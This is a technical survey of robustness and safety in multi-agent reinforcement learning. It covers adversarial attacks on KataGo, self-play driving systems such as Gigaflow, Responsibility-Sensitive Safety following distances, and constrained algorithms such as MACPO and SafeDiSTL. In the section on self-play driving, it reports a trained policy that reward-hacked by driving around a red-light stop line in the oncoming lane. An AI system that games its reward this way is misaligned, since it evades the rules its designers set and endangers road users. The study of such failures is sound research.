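Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested another possible cause, the type of neural network, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, which might make large rings hard to assess. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which doesn't have that restriction, but a retrained attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They now consider self-play a likely cause, although a general weakness of deep learning could also explain the result.

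### What adversarial training achieved

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on more such positions. A new ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. After KataGo also trained on examples of this attack, a further variant won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The researchers also found an attack that needed no ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit and won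 91% of games at 512 visits.

They next tried nine rounds of training. In each round, a defender learned to beat the latest attacker, and a new attacker then learned to beat that defender. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The training therefore protected against some attacks that took little computing power to train, provided KataGo had time to search.

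These results show that failed attacks are weak evidence that a defense is secure. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did poorly and the defender looked fairly secure. The final attacker beat all three defenders, so the earlier attackers had probably become stuck during training.

### Populations and leagues

Training with a population of partners improves an agent's average result across that population, but the agent can still fail with individual partners. An agent that scores 100 with nineteen partners and 0 with the twentieth averages 95. Adversarial training targets the worst case, but it is hard to apply to cooperation because a partner trained to minimize the shared reward would sabotage the work, and the agent would learn to act alone.

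For games with opponents, Wang et al. and Tseng et al. suggest leagues, in which an agent trains against a growing collection of strategies. One such method, policy-space response oracles, calculates an equilibrium among the policies it already has, trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, and adds it to the collection. If no new policy can do better against the mixture, the mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game. This would restore the worst-case guarantee, but in practice training finds only a good response, not necessarily the best one. As the attackers that got stuck show, failing to find a better policy doesn't mean that none exists.

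Leagues also require a lot of computing power. In the nine rounds of adversarial training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. DeepNash learned the board game Stratego by a method designed to approximate an equilibrium directly, which might avoid some of this computation. Tseng and colleagues list the method as a possible approach for Go but did not test it.

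They also propose letting the defender keep learning while attackers search for weaknesses. This would make a fixed exploit less useful, but the defender's policy would change after release, so earlier safety tests would no longer describe the policy in use.

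## Learned driving policies and fixed safety rules

On public roads, a learned driving policy constantly meets drivers it never trained with. Self-play agents failed at Hanabi in the same situation. Developers can try to make the policy safe by putting fixed rules around it, or by training it among so many simulated drivers that it rarely crashes. The case for fixed rules starts from a statistical problem with training.

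### Why crash penalties are hard to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that penalizing crashes in the reward can't make a learned driving policy safe enough. Suppose an ordinary drive earns between −1 and 1, and a drive that ends in a crash earns $-r$. If a fraction $p$ of drives end in a crash, crashes lower the average reward by about $pr$. A policy that overtakes recklessly might earn a few tenths more on ordinary drives, so learning will favor it unless $pr$ is at least that large. So $r$ must be of order $1/p$ or more.

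A penalty of that size makes the reward extremely variable:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)\ge pr^2-(pr+1-p)^2$$

With $r=1/p$, the right-hand side is about $1/p-4$. In the paper's example, $p=10^{-9}$, so the penalty is a billion and the variance is roughly a billion too. The standard deviation is about 31,600, even though the rewards of ordinary drives differ by at most 2. Estimating a policy's average reward to within about 0.1 would take 100 billion drives.

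Suppose the car updates its policy after every million drives. About 999 in 1,000 batches contain no crash, so the penalty has no effect. In the other batch, one crash lowers the average reward by 1,000, and a basic policy-gradient update discourages every decision in that drive, including the many that had nothing to do with the crash. A common way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, such as an estimate of the expected reward, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

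### Learned goals and a fixed planner

Their solution was to take safety out of the reward. A learned policy chooses "Desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a decision for each nearby car (give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it). A planner that does not learn then looks for the path that best fits these goals. If the policy chooses to give way, for example, the planner favors paths that reach the crossing point at least half a second after the other car. Whatever Desires the policy has chosen, the planner rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to another car's predicted position at about the same time.

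The paper applies the design to a double merge, where cars enter a stretch of road from both sides and some have to cross to the opposite side. The policy first imitated human drivers and then improved through a form of self-play. Two groups of cars took turns learning over ten rounds. While one group learned, the other kept its policies fixed, so neither had to adapt to policies that were still changing. The paper presents this as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment and gives no crash rates.

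The hard constraints had two gaps. They relied on predictions of where other cars would go, which can be wrong. The planned path also covered only one second, but a car at 16 m/s, the speed in the paper's example, needs two seconds to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s². A path with no collision in the next second can still lead to a later crash that braking can't prevent.

### The safe following distance

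A year later, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) replaced the predictions with limits on what a car must be ready for. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), states five common-sense rules mathematically. Drivers must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. They must take care where visibility is poor, and they must avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

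For the first rule, take a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$, during which it may still be accelerating at up to $a$. It travels up to $v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2$ in that time and reaches speed $v_r+a\rho$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. A car that brakes steadily at $b$ from speed $v$ stops after $v^2/2b$, so the gap has to be at least

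$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the formula takes $b_{\min}$ to be smaller than $b_{\max}$. The gap may widen at first if the front car is faster, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until both cars stop.

Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, $a=2$, $b_{\min}=4$ and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s². These values are illustrative. Then

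$$d_{\min}=20+1+\frac{22^2}{8}-\frac{20^2}{16}=56.5\text{ meters}$$

The rear car takes 2.8 seconds to cover that distance. With a response time of 0.2 seconds, which is more realistic for a computer, the gap falls to 31 meters.

When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder once the response time has passed, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap was safe at the start, so the formula rules out a collision during the response time and the braking. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so by induction the rear car never hits the front one.

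When many cars are nearby, the self-driving car calculates an acceleration limit for each of them and obeys the strictest, so it never has to search the joint actions of all the cars. This works only because the rules make the rear car responsible for keeping a safe distance. If a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, one rule could require it to accelerate while another required it to brake for the car ahead.

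### What the proof assumes about other drivers

The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ and never reverses. Suppose the rear car in the example keeps a gap of exactly 56.5 meters, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the rear car brakes no harder than the rule requires, it hits the front car at about 23 km/h. Allowing for 10 m/s² would require a gap of 61.5 meters. Allowing for braking of any strength would require 81.5 meters, because the rear car would have to treat the front one as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that option because traffic could not flow normally, and want regulators to set the values.

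The RSS paper also acknowledges that no rule can prevent every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't escape a neighbor that swerves into it. RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash, and that no crashes will happen if all road users follow the rules. The first guarantee depends on how RSS defines cause, which makes a driver who fails to respond properly responsible. That may help a manufacturer in court, but it doesn't protect passengers from other drivers' mistakes. The result about following distance is more useful for safety because it rules out a type of collision, as long as its assumptions hold.

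*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that cars obeying the rules for a single direction of travel don't collide, and translates the model into code in a way that preserves the proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether real sensors, brakes and drivers meet the proof's assumptions.

### Gigaflow's self-taught drivers

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, instead relied on reward and scale alone. At Apple, they built a simulator called Gigaflow and trained one neural network to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in it, up to 150 per simulated world. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Training used no recordings of human driving.

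The reward has terms for reaching goals, making progress and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable driving. Each agent gets its own random weights for these terms and can't observe other agents' weights. Some agents are therefore cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Training also makes up to 5% of agents temporarily blind to other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason, so that the rest learn not to depend on cooperation.

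With discounted rewards, running a red light yields a higher return than waiting if the wait is long enough. The researchers therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds in training, and report that the policy also waits at the longer red lights in the benchmarks.

These policies became good at avoiding crashes without a penalty anywhere near $1/p$. In a 2026 version of the reward, from a project modeled on Gigaflow, an agent earns 0.25 for each waypoint, and the penalty for a crash at 36 km/h is at most 2, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. The agent also loses any later reward if the crash ends its drive. The 2016 argument assumes that the reward gained by recklessness is about as large as the reward for an ordinary drive. In most traffic, braking a little earlier loses almost no reward, so a small penalty is probably enough to make it worthwhile. Crashes are also common early in training,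 when the policy is still poor. Later, Gigaflow discards up to 80% of its data, mainly routine driving, and learns from the rest. Rare events still limit learning, but less severely than the calculation for $p=10^{-9}$ suggests.

### Three million kilometers in simulation

The same policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blame all of them on faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they consider five of those collisions avoidable. The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios come from recordings of real traffic, but the other vehicles follow a simple formula and don't react as people would.

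In a separate long test in Gigaflow, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometers, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometers. But the researchers changed the conditions for this test: they reduced the random disturbances in how vehicles move, let the agents act more often, and made every agent prioritize safety. The test therefore measures how well copies of one policy drive together when all of them are set to be careful.

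The Waymax results show that the policy's crash rate depends heavily on the setting. The policy had five avoidable collisions in 44,097 benchmark scenarios of 8 to 14 seconds each, or about one per 20 to 35 hours of driving. That is thousands of times the rate of one incident in 17.5 years. The recorded scenarios may be harder than ordinary driving, and the researchers mention perception errors and erratic traffic as contributing causes. Even so, the 17.5-year figure can't be used to estimate how often the policy would crash among other drivers.

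In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned against this kind of evidence. They wanted a fatality rate of one per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers, and calculated that demonstrating it would take about 30 billion miles. Any change to the software would mean repeating those miles. Gigaflow removes much of that difficulty because it could simulate a billion hours in about 113 days on one machine, for less than $100,000.

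Their objection to simulators still stands. A simulator that predicts one policy's crash rate perfectly may fail for the next if the new policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and the simulator doesn't model that confusion. Self-play makes this problem worse, because the other drivers are copies of the policy, and they are the least likely to respond to its odd behavior as a confused human would.

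### Traffic rules that self-play didn't teach

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for real use in Tartu, Estonia. Their better policy scored 29 on CARLA's main test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. The Tartu policy had a tenth as many parameters and only 57 years of simulated experience, so the gap doesn't refute the earlier results. It hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's and lost points mainly by breaking traffic rules.

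Some of the red-light violations were reward hacking, meaning the policy earned reward in a way the designers did not intend. The training simulator penalized cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the others occurred because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently.

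Priority at junctions is a better example of a convention that works only among copies. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a side-road car that was supposed to give way. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the main-road car gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once, so the cars were evidently using some other cue. A person on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait. In CARLA, where other software controls the traffic, the policy created a dangerous situation in 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers reviewed. They conclude that the policy relies too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation and that its collision rate is too high for real roads.

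Other recent projects combine self-play with human data or more varied training. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a policy trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of tests with rule-based traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Training on 10,000 maps without human data reduced it to 3.2%. More varied roads evidently helped more than human examples here, much as varied kitchens helped the cooking agents.

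It is less clear how much self-play contributes. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that trained with up to ten copies of itself with one that trained only among recorded and rule-based vehicles. The self-play policy did about as well on average over six tests, even though it received twice as many updates. This is a reason not to credit self-play with everything that large-scale simulation achieves, although tests with rule-based traffic may miss some of the benefit of learning among drivers who react.

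### Which way to pull over

Policies can pick up some local conventions from the map. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that its self-play policies drove on the left in left-hand traffic without being explicitly trained to. But maps leave out other conventions, such as which way to pull over for an ambulance. The American and Indian driving models from the first section clashed on this rule. In that experiment, by Hammond and colleagues, a vision model described a two-lane road in words, and each language model chose an action such as changing lanes or keeping its speed. A run counted as a failure if the two choices blocked the ambulance.

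The researchers call this a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. They also don't report testing two American or two Indian models together. Such a pair would presumably pull over to the same side, but without that test, the fine-tuning could have caused some of the failures, rather than the conflicting conventions.

Keeping the following distance that RSS requires would not have solved the problem, because two cars can keep a safe distance from everything around them and still block an ambulance. More self-play might not have solved it either, since each policy could score perfectly with copies of itself and still fail to coordinate with a different policy. The cars need a shared rule or time to agree on one, and Hammond and colleagues warn that split-second decisions may not leave that time.

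### Self-play with a safety layer

Companies that use self-play for real vehicles now combine it with fixed checks. Mobileye trains its driving policy by self-play among simulated cars, buses and pedestrians, and runs a separate, faster system that includes the safety layer. Techtime reports that Shashua, who co-wrote the 2016 argument, described this as the first full commercial use of the idea in an autonomous vehicle's decision-making. He and Shalev-Shwartz still hold their original concern. Their *Driving The Long Tail* (2026) argues that adding data and computing power is too slow a way to reach very low error rates in rare, dangerous situations.

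PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, describes a similar design in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Simulated drivers first learn by self-play, and the company then creates conflicts among them, such as having 60% of them change lanes at once. The truck's policy learns from these encounters and from more than 7 million miles of human driving. A layer called Guardrails checks the proposed paths for collisions before the truck acts. PlusAI says the system's safety is moving beyond human capability, but gives no crash figures from the road.

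Combining a learned policy with a layer of fixed safety rules makes sense because the two fail in different circumstances. The layer can block a dangerous choice that was too rare to affect training, while a policy trained on a wide range of situations may cope when another driver brakes harder than the rules assume. But the layer also changes how the vehicle drives, and therefore how other drivers respond. Crash rates from simulations without the layer don't apply to a vehicle that has it, so developers have to repeat the tests with the layer on.

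## MACPO and limits on a team's expected cost

The safe following distance works because engineers could define a safe gap between two cars in advance. Nobody has such a rule for many teams of robots, so designers measure harm as a cost and limit how much the team may incur. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced MACPO, an algorithm that builds such limits into training. It is meant to raise the team's reward with every update while keeping every agent within its cost limit.

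### A budget for every agent

The model is a constrained Markov game in which all agents share one reward. Each agent $i$ also has one or more costs $C_j^i(s,a^i)$, which depend on the state and on that agent's own action. A joint policy $\pi$ is feasible if every expected total stays within its budget:

$$J_j^i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_j^i(s_t,a_t^i)\Big]\le c_j^i$$

In this model, one agent's action can't change another's cost in the same step, but it can still lead to a state where the other incurs costs later. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger, but the disrupted traffic can create hazards for them soon after.

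### Updating one agent at a time

If all agents change their policies at once, each works out its change on the assumption that the others will stay as they were. MACPO therefore updates them in turn. It relies on the advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$, which is how much better a joint action is than the current joint policy's average in that state. For any game, this splits into one term per agent:

$$A_\pi(s,a^1,\dots,a^n)=\sum_{h=1}^{n}A_\pi^{h}(s,a^{1:h-1},a^h)$$

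The term for agent $h$ is what its action adds, given the actions of the agents before it, while the agents after it still follow their current policies. The identity holds because the intermediate values cancel in the sum. Unlike QMIX, the identity requires no assumption about how the agents' values combine.

In the climbing game, suppose the agents play a1 and b1 and receive 7. Moving to a0 and b0 would give them 11, an advantage of 4. If A updates first, its move to a0 contributes −37, because the payoff drops from 7 to −30. B's move to b0 then contributes 41, for a total of 4. But A has to decide before B moves, so it stays with a1. Taking turns prevents the reward from falling, but because this rules out A's first move, it can also leave the team at 7.

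In each iteration, the algorithm estimates the advantages and puts the agents in a random order. Each agent in turn looks for the policy with the highest expected advantage, given the new policies of the agents before it, minus a penalty for moving away from its old policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies have identical action probabilities and grows as those probabilities move further apart. The agent considers only policies that keep its own estimated cost within budget and are close enough to its old policy not to push any other agent over budget.

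### The bound on each agent's cost

To estimate costs before anyone tries the new policies, Gu and colleagues use a bound that they call Lemma 4.3. If the joint policy changes from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$, then

$$J_j^i(\bar\pi)-J_j^i(\pi)\le L+\nu\,(D_1+\dots+D_n),\qquad \nu=\frac{4\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The term $L$ estimates how much agent $i$'s new policy changes its own cost, using the states that the old joint policy visits. The last term allows for error, since the new policies will visit other states. It adds up every agent's KL divergence $D_h$, measured in the state where that agent's old and new policies differ most, and multiplies the sum by a coefficient $\nu$. In this coefficient, $M$ is the largest absolute value of agent $i$'s own cost advantage. Theorem 4.4 states that under the algorithm the reward never falls and every cost stays within budget after every update.

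The allowance is very large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, the coefficient is $4\times0.99/0.01^2=39{,}600$. Keeping the allowance below 1 therefore limits the agents' summed divergence to about 0.000025. If only one agent changes, and it starts with equal probabilities for two actions, it can raise the probability of one action from 50% to about 50.4%. If ten such agents split this divergence equally, each can raise it to about 50.1%. Learning at this pace would take an impractical number of updates.

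### An effect the bound leaves out

The lemma also has a gap, as a small example shows. Robot 1 is parked with a flat battery, and robot 2 has a 1% chance of clipping it while driving past. After a collision, robot 1 incurs a cost of 1 at the next step and the episode ends. Because robot 1's actions have no effect, its cost advantage is zero in every state, so $L$ and the coefficient $\nu$ are both zero. The lemma therefore implies that robot 1's expected cost can't rise, whatever robot 2 does. But if robot 2 starts cutting the corner and increases the chance of a collision to 10%, that cost rises from 0.0099 to 0.099.

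The error comes from how the proof applies a theorem about single learners to a team. For a team, the theorem requires the advantage of the complete joint action, but the proof uses agent $i$'s own cost advantage, which averages over the other agents' old policies and so omits the direct effect of their changes. The missing effect is the kind of delayed harm in the red-light example. When the coefficient isn't zero, the allowance may cover this effect, but it can't be relied on to do so for small changes, because KL divergence shrinks with the square of a change, while the effect shrinks only in proportion to it.

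The safety half of Theorem 4.4 depends on the lemma, so it has the same gap. Splitting up the cost advantage the same way as the reward advantage would close this gap, because each agent would then count what its change adds to everyone's costs. The coefficient would keep its form, with the largest joint cost advantage replacing the largest individual one, so the figure of 39,600 would still apply.

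### What the practical version gives up

With neural networks, nobody can check the divergence in every state, so the practical version of MACPO limits the average divergence over sampled states. It also drops the error allowance from the cost constraint. It treats reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters and the divergence as quadratic, solves the simpler problem, and shortens the step until the policy improves on the sampled data and stays within the cost limit. If the policy still exceeds that limit, a recovery step lowers the cost without regard to reward.

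In most of the experiments, the limit on each agent's average divergence was 0.0065, about 260 times the 0.000025 calculated above. With the same coefficient, the allowance for one agent would be at least 257. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of only 100, so at this step size the bound doesn't rule out anything. The theory also lets each agent act on the full state, but the trained agents act on their own observations. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) adds that sampling errors and a limited search for the step size are further differences between the software and the theorem.

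When agents share a cost, their combined updates can push it over the limit even if each update passes the check in the practical version of MACPO, because each agent compares only its own effect with the limit. Suppose two robots carry one load, and dropping it counts as a cost for both. The expected cost is 0.08 and the limit is 0.10. Each robot finds a faster policy that it estimates will add 0.02. Both changes pass the check, and the expected cost rises to about 0.12.

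### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method replaces the hard limit with a price. The team maximizes its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, and after each update the algorithm adjusts the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

Here $J_C$ is the current expected cost, $d$ is the budget and $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment to the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier rises while the team is over budget and falls while it is under. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a high final multiplier means the team is giving up a lot of reward to reduce its expected cost.

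Suppose a team can drive fast, for a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 4, or carefully, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 1. The limit on expected cost is 2. Driving fast is better whenever the penalty per unit of cost is below 2/3. With a step size of $\alpha=0.1$, the penalty rises by 0.2 after each update where the team drives fast and falls by 0.1 after each update where it drives carefully. The penalty ends up hovering around 2/3, and the team drives fast about a third of the time. Its cost therefore averages 2 over training, but if training stops while the team is driving fast, the finished policy has an expected cost of 4, twice the limit. Real policies change more gradually, so the swings are usually milder.

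Gu and colleagues also built MAPPO-Lagrangian, a Lagrangian algorithm that again updates the agents in turn. It is simpler than MACPO and avoids a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters. At the start of each agent's turn, it resets the Lagrange multiplier and then adjusts it only five times, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge may be too few early in training.

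### Results on simulated robots

The original experiments used simulated robots whose joints or limbs were separate agents. In one group of tasks, an ant-like robot walked along a corridor and incurred a cost of 1 for each time step in which it was within 1.8 meters of a wall or had fallen over. In another, two robot arms had to fit a peg into a hole without touching marked areas. Each algorithm ran with five random seeds.

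Both new algorithms brought costs down to zero or close to it, while three algorithms without cost limits kept violating the constraints. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, and MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. Meeting the constraints meant giving up some reward. No algorithm earned more reward on any task than HAPPO, an unconstrained method that also updates agents in turn. These results are good evidence that the methods can control costs in practice, but weaker evidence that they can keep separate robots from getting in each other's way, since most of the agents were parts of the same body and had the same obstacles to avoid.

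Later comparisons have been less consistent. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) reports that MACPO had a safety cost of 66 on a simulated robot hand, while MAPPO-Lagrangian had none. Other researchers tested MACPO on different tasks and found it too cautious.

### Starting out over budget

Theorem 4.4 covers every joint policy in the sequence, including the initial one, so the team's initial policy must already meet the cost limits. If it doesn't, the formula for how far an agent's policy may change gives a negative distance, and no policy qualifies. Gu and colleagues still started their robots with unsafe policies, and report that the robots quickly learned to meet the limits. The theorem doesn't cover that period or limit the harm done during it.

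This hardly matters in a simulator, but designers working with real machines would need to start with a safe policy. Standing still may be safe enough for warehouse robots, but not for a car on a highway or a drone in the air.

### Meeting the budget while robots fall over

A team can meet its budget exactly and still fail badly in some episodes. The ant tasks had a budget of 0.2, a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps. A robot that spends an entire episode on its back incurs a discounted cost of about 100, so by the definition of $J$ above, this can happen in one episode out of 500 without exceeding the budget.

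Late failures count for much less. If a robot falls halfway through and stays down, the remaining 500 steps add only 0.65 to the episode's cost, so it could fall this way in 30% of episodes and still meet the budget. A discount factor of 0.999 would raise the cost of such a fall to about 239, but it would also raise the coefficient in the lemma from 39,600 to about 4 million, making the theoretical guarantee even harder to use.

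An alternative is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, called the conditional value-at-risk. If one episode in 500 costs 100 and the others cost nothing, the overall average is 0.2, but the average over the worst 1% is 20. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply this measure to teams in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Safety Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*. Their critic estimates the whole distribution of costs instead of only the average. They prove that reward improves steadily within the limit, and report more reward and fewer violations than earlier methods on a standard set of simulated tasks.

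The measure is still an average, so it permits individual violations. It is also harder to estimate. If an accident happens about once in 500 episodes, a team would need about 5,000 episodes to have ten, and its policy would probably have changed many times by then.

### Who should pay for a shared accident

When three robots push a package into an obstacle, the team incurs the cost as a whole. Zheng and colleagues illustrate why penalizing all three equally can fail. To get the package around the obstacle, one robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing towards the goal. An equal penalty discourages all three from what they were doing, including the two that were pushing in the right direction, and the team ends up in deadlock.

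Their method, SafeDiSTL, assigns a cost only when a violation is worse than any earlier one in the episode, and the cost is the increase. If the package breaches its safe distance from an obstacle by 2 cm, then 5 cm, then 3 cm, the costs are 2, 3 and 0, which add up to the worst violation. The method then divides each cost among the robots in proportion to how strongly each robot's action at that step affected the safety margin over the whole episode, which it calculates by tracing backwards through the simulator. If the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, a cost of 3 becomes 5.4, 1.8 and 1.8 in the individual learning signals, which still average 3. The weight on cost still depends on the undivided total.

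The table gives results with one obstacle, averaged over six training runs. MAPPO has no cost limit.

| Method | Reached the goal | No violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL, equal shares | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

The version with equal shares mostly avoided violations by not delivering the package. Adjusting the penalty weight in a different way raised its combined success to 5.6%, still far below SafeDiSTL's 35.6%. The comparison with equal shares is the best evidence for dividing the cost, because MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian also differed from SafeDiSTL in their cost signals and in having a separate network for each robot. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's combined success fell to 3.5%, against 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and SafeDiSTL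 had more episodes with a violation.

The benefit also depends on the task. Four robots that had to stay within communication range while passing obstacles succeeded safely in 43.9% of episodes with SafeDiSTL and in 2.6% with equal shares. In a traffic network where six districts had to avoid overloading a shared center, both versions almost eliminated overloading, but equal shares kept 78.6% of MAPPO's completed trips, compared with 71.4% for SafeDiSTL. Each district's traffic affects the center in much the same way, so there was probably less to gain from working out which districts were responsible for overloading.

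SafeDiSTL needs a simulator through which it can calculate derivatives, or many extra simulations to approximate them. It also measures the strength of a robot's influence but not its direction, so a robot that pushes the package away from an obstacle can receive as large a share of the cost as one that pushes the package towards it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the divided costs don't give an unbiased estimate of how the policies should change.

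### Limits that apply in every state

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) replaces the budget with a requirement that a safety margin $h(x)$ be non-negative in every state the team visits. Some states are safe now but bound to lead to unsafe ones, a problem that average costs hide. For example, a car may not have hit a wall yet but already be too close to stop.

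Their method therefore learns which states the team can keep safe indefinitely. Each agent has a safety policy, which ignores reward, and a task policy. The value of the joint safety policy $\pi_h$ depends on the margins along the path it produces:

$$V_h(x)=\inf_{t\ge0}\gamma_h^{t+1}h(x_t)$$

This is non-negative exactly when the path never violates the limit. In states where it is non-negative, the task policies pursue reward but may choose only joint actions that lead to another such state. In other states, the agents follow their safety policies. The agents again update in turn, so five agents with ten actions each compare 50 options per state instead of 100,000 joint actions.

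Li and Azizan prove that this process converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, a feasible joint policy $\pi^*$ that no agent can improve by a change that keeps the joint policy feasible:

$$J(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\le J(\pi^*)\quad\text{whenever }(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\text{ is feasible}$$

If the two cars at the junction share their rewards and a crash is infeasible, "A goes, B waits" and "A waits, B goes" are both generalised equilibria. The equilibrium in which each car chooses at random whether to go isn't a generalised equilibrium, because both cars sometimes go and crash. MACPO has no comparable result, since its theorem doesn't establish that the policies converge.

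The method can converge without finding every safe option. For example, a tilting shelf might fall unless two robots push against it together. If both safety policies start out not pushing, neither robot has a reason to change, because one robot pushing alone can't hold the shelf. The method then classifies the fall as unavoidable, although the robots could prevent it together. Li and Azizan acknowledge that the safe region their method finds depends on the starting policies and the order of updates.

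The proof covers problems with a finite number of states and deterministic outcomes. For larger problems, neural networks are trained to approximate the method. The proof doesn't extend to these networks, but the paper reports that they achieve higher rewards with fewer violations than earlier algorithms.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, also replace total cost with the worst future violation, for systems that move continuously. Their agents minimize a task cost, such as distance from a target, and the method looks for the smallest cap $z$ on that cost for which

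$$\min_{\pi}\max\Big\{\text{worst future violation},\ \text{task cost}-z\Big\}\le0$$

Suppose one joint policy has a task cost of 3 but violates the safety limit by 0.5, and another has a task cost of 5 and always stays 0.1 inside the limit. A policy qualifies if the larger of its safety violation and its task cost minus $z$ is at most zero. At $z=3$, this value is 0.5 for the first policy and 2 for the second, so neither qualifies. The smallest $z$ that works is 5, where the safe policy qualifies. A lower task cost cannot offset the violation, whereas it could under a Lagrangian penalty, and the violation counts in full however late it occurs.

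Earlier versions of this idea trained with random values of $z$, then searched for the right one at every step of operation. Wang and colleagues calculate $z$ during training, so the finished policies can act without a search. In tests on simulated robots and moving particles, their method had nearly the lowest task cost and the fewest violations in every scenario, while MACPO strongly suppressed violations but was too conservative. They also prove that the equation behind the method has exactly one solution, but not that the networks find it. In two tasks, setting $z$ too low greatly increased violations and only slightly reduced task cost, so the method's safety depends on how accurately the networks estimate $z$.

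### When observations are slightly wrong

All these methods train policies on observations that the designers assume are accurate. Zhu and colleagues tested trained policies by adding small errors to some of the agents' observations. On the robot-hand task, errors chosen to cause harm, added to the observations of three of the six agents, raised MACPO's safety cost from 66 to about 130, while its reward was 538, slightly above its usual 526. MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost rose from 0 to 21, also with no loss of reward.

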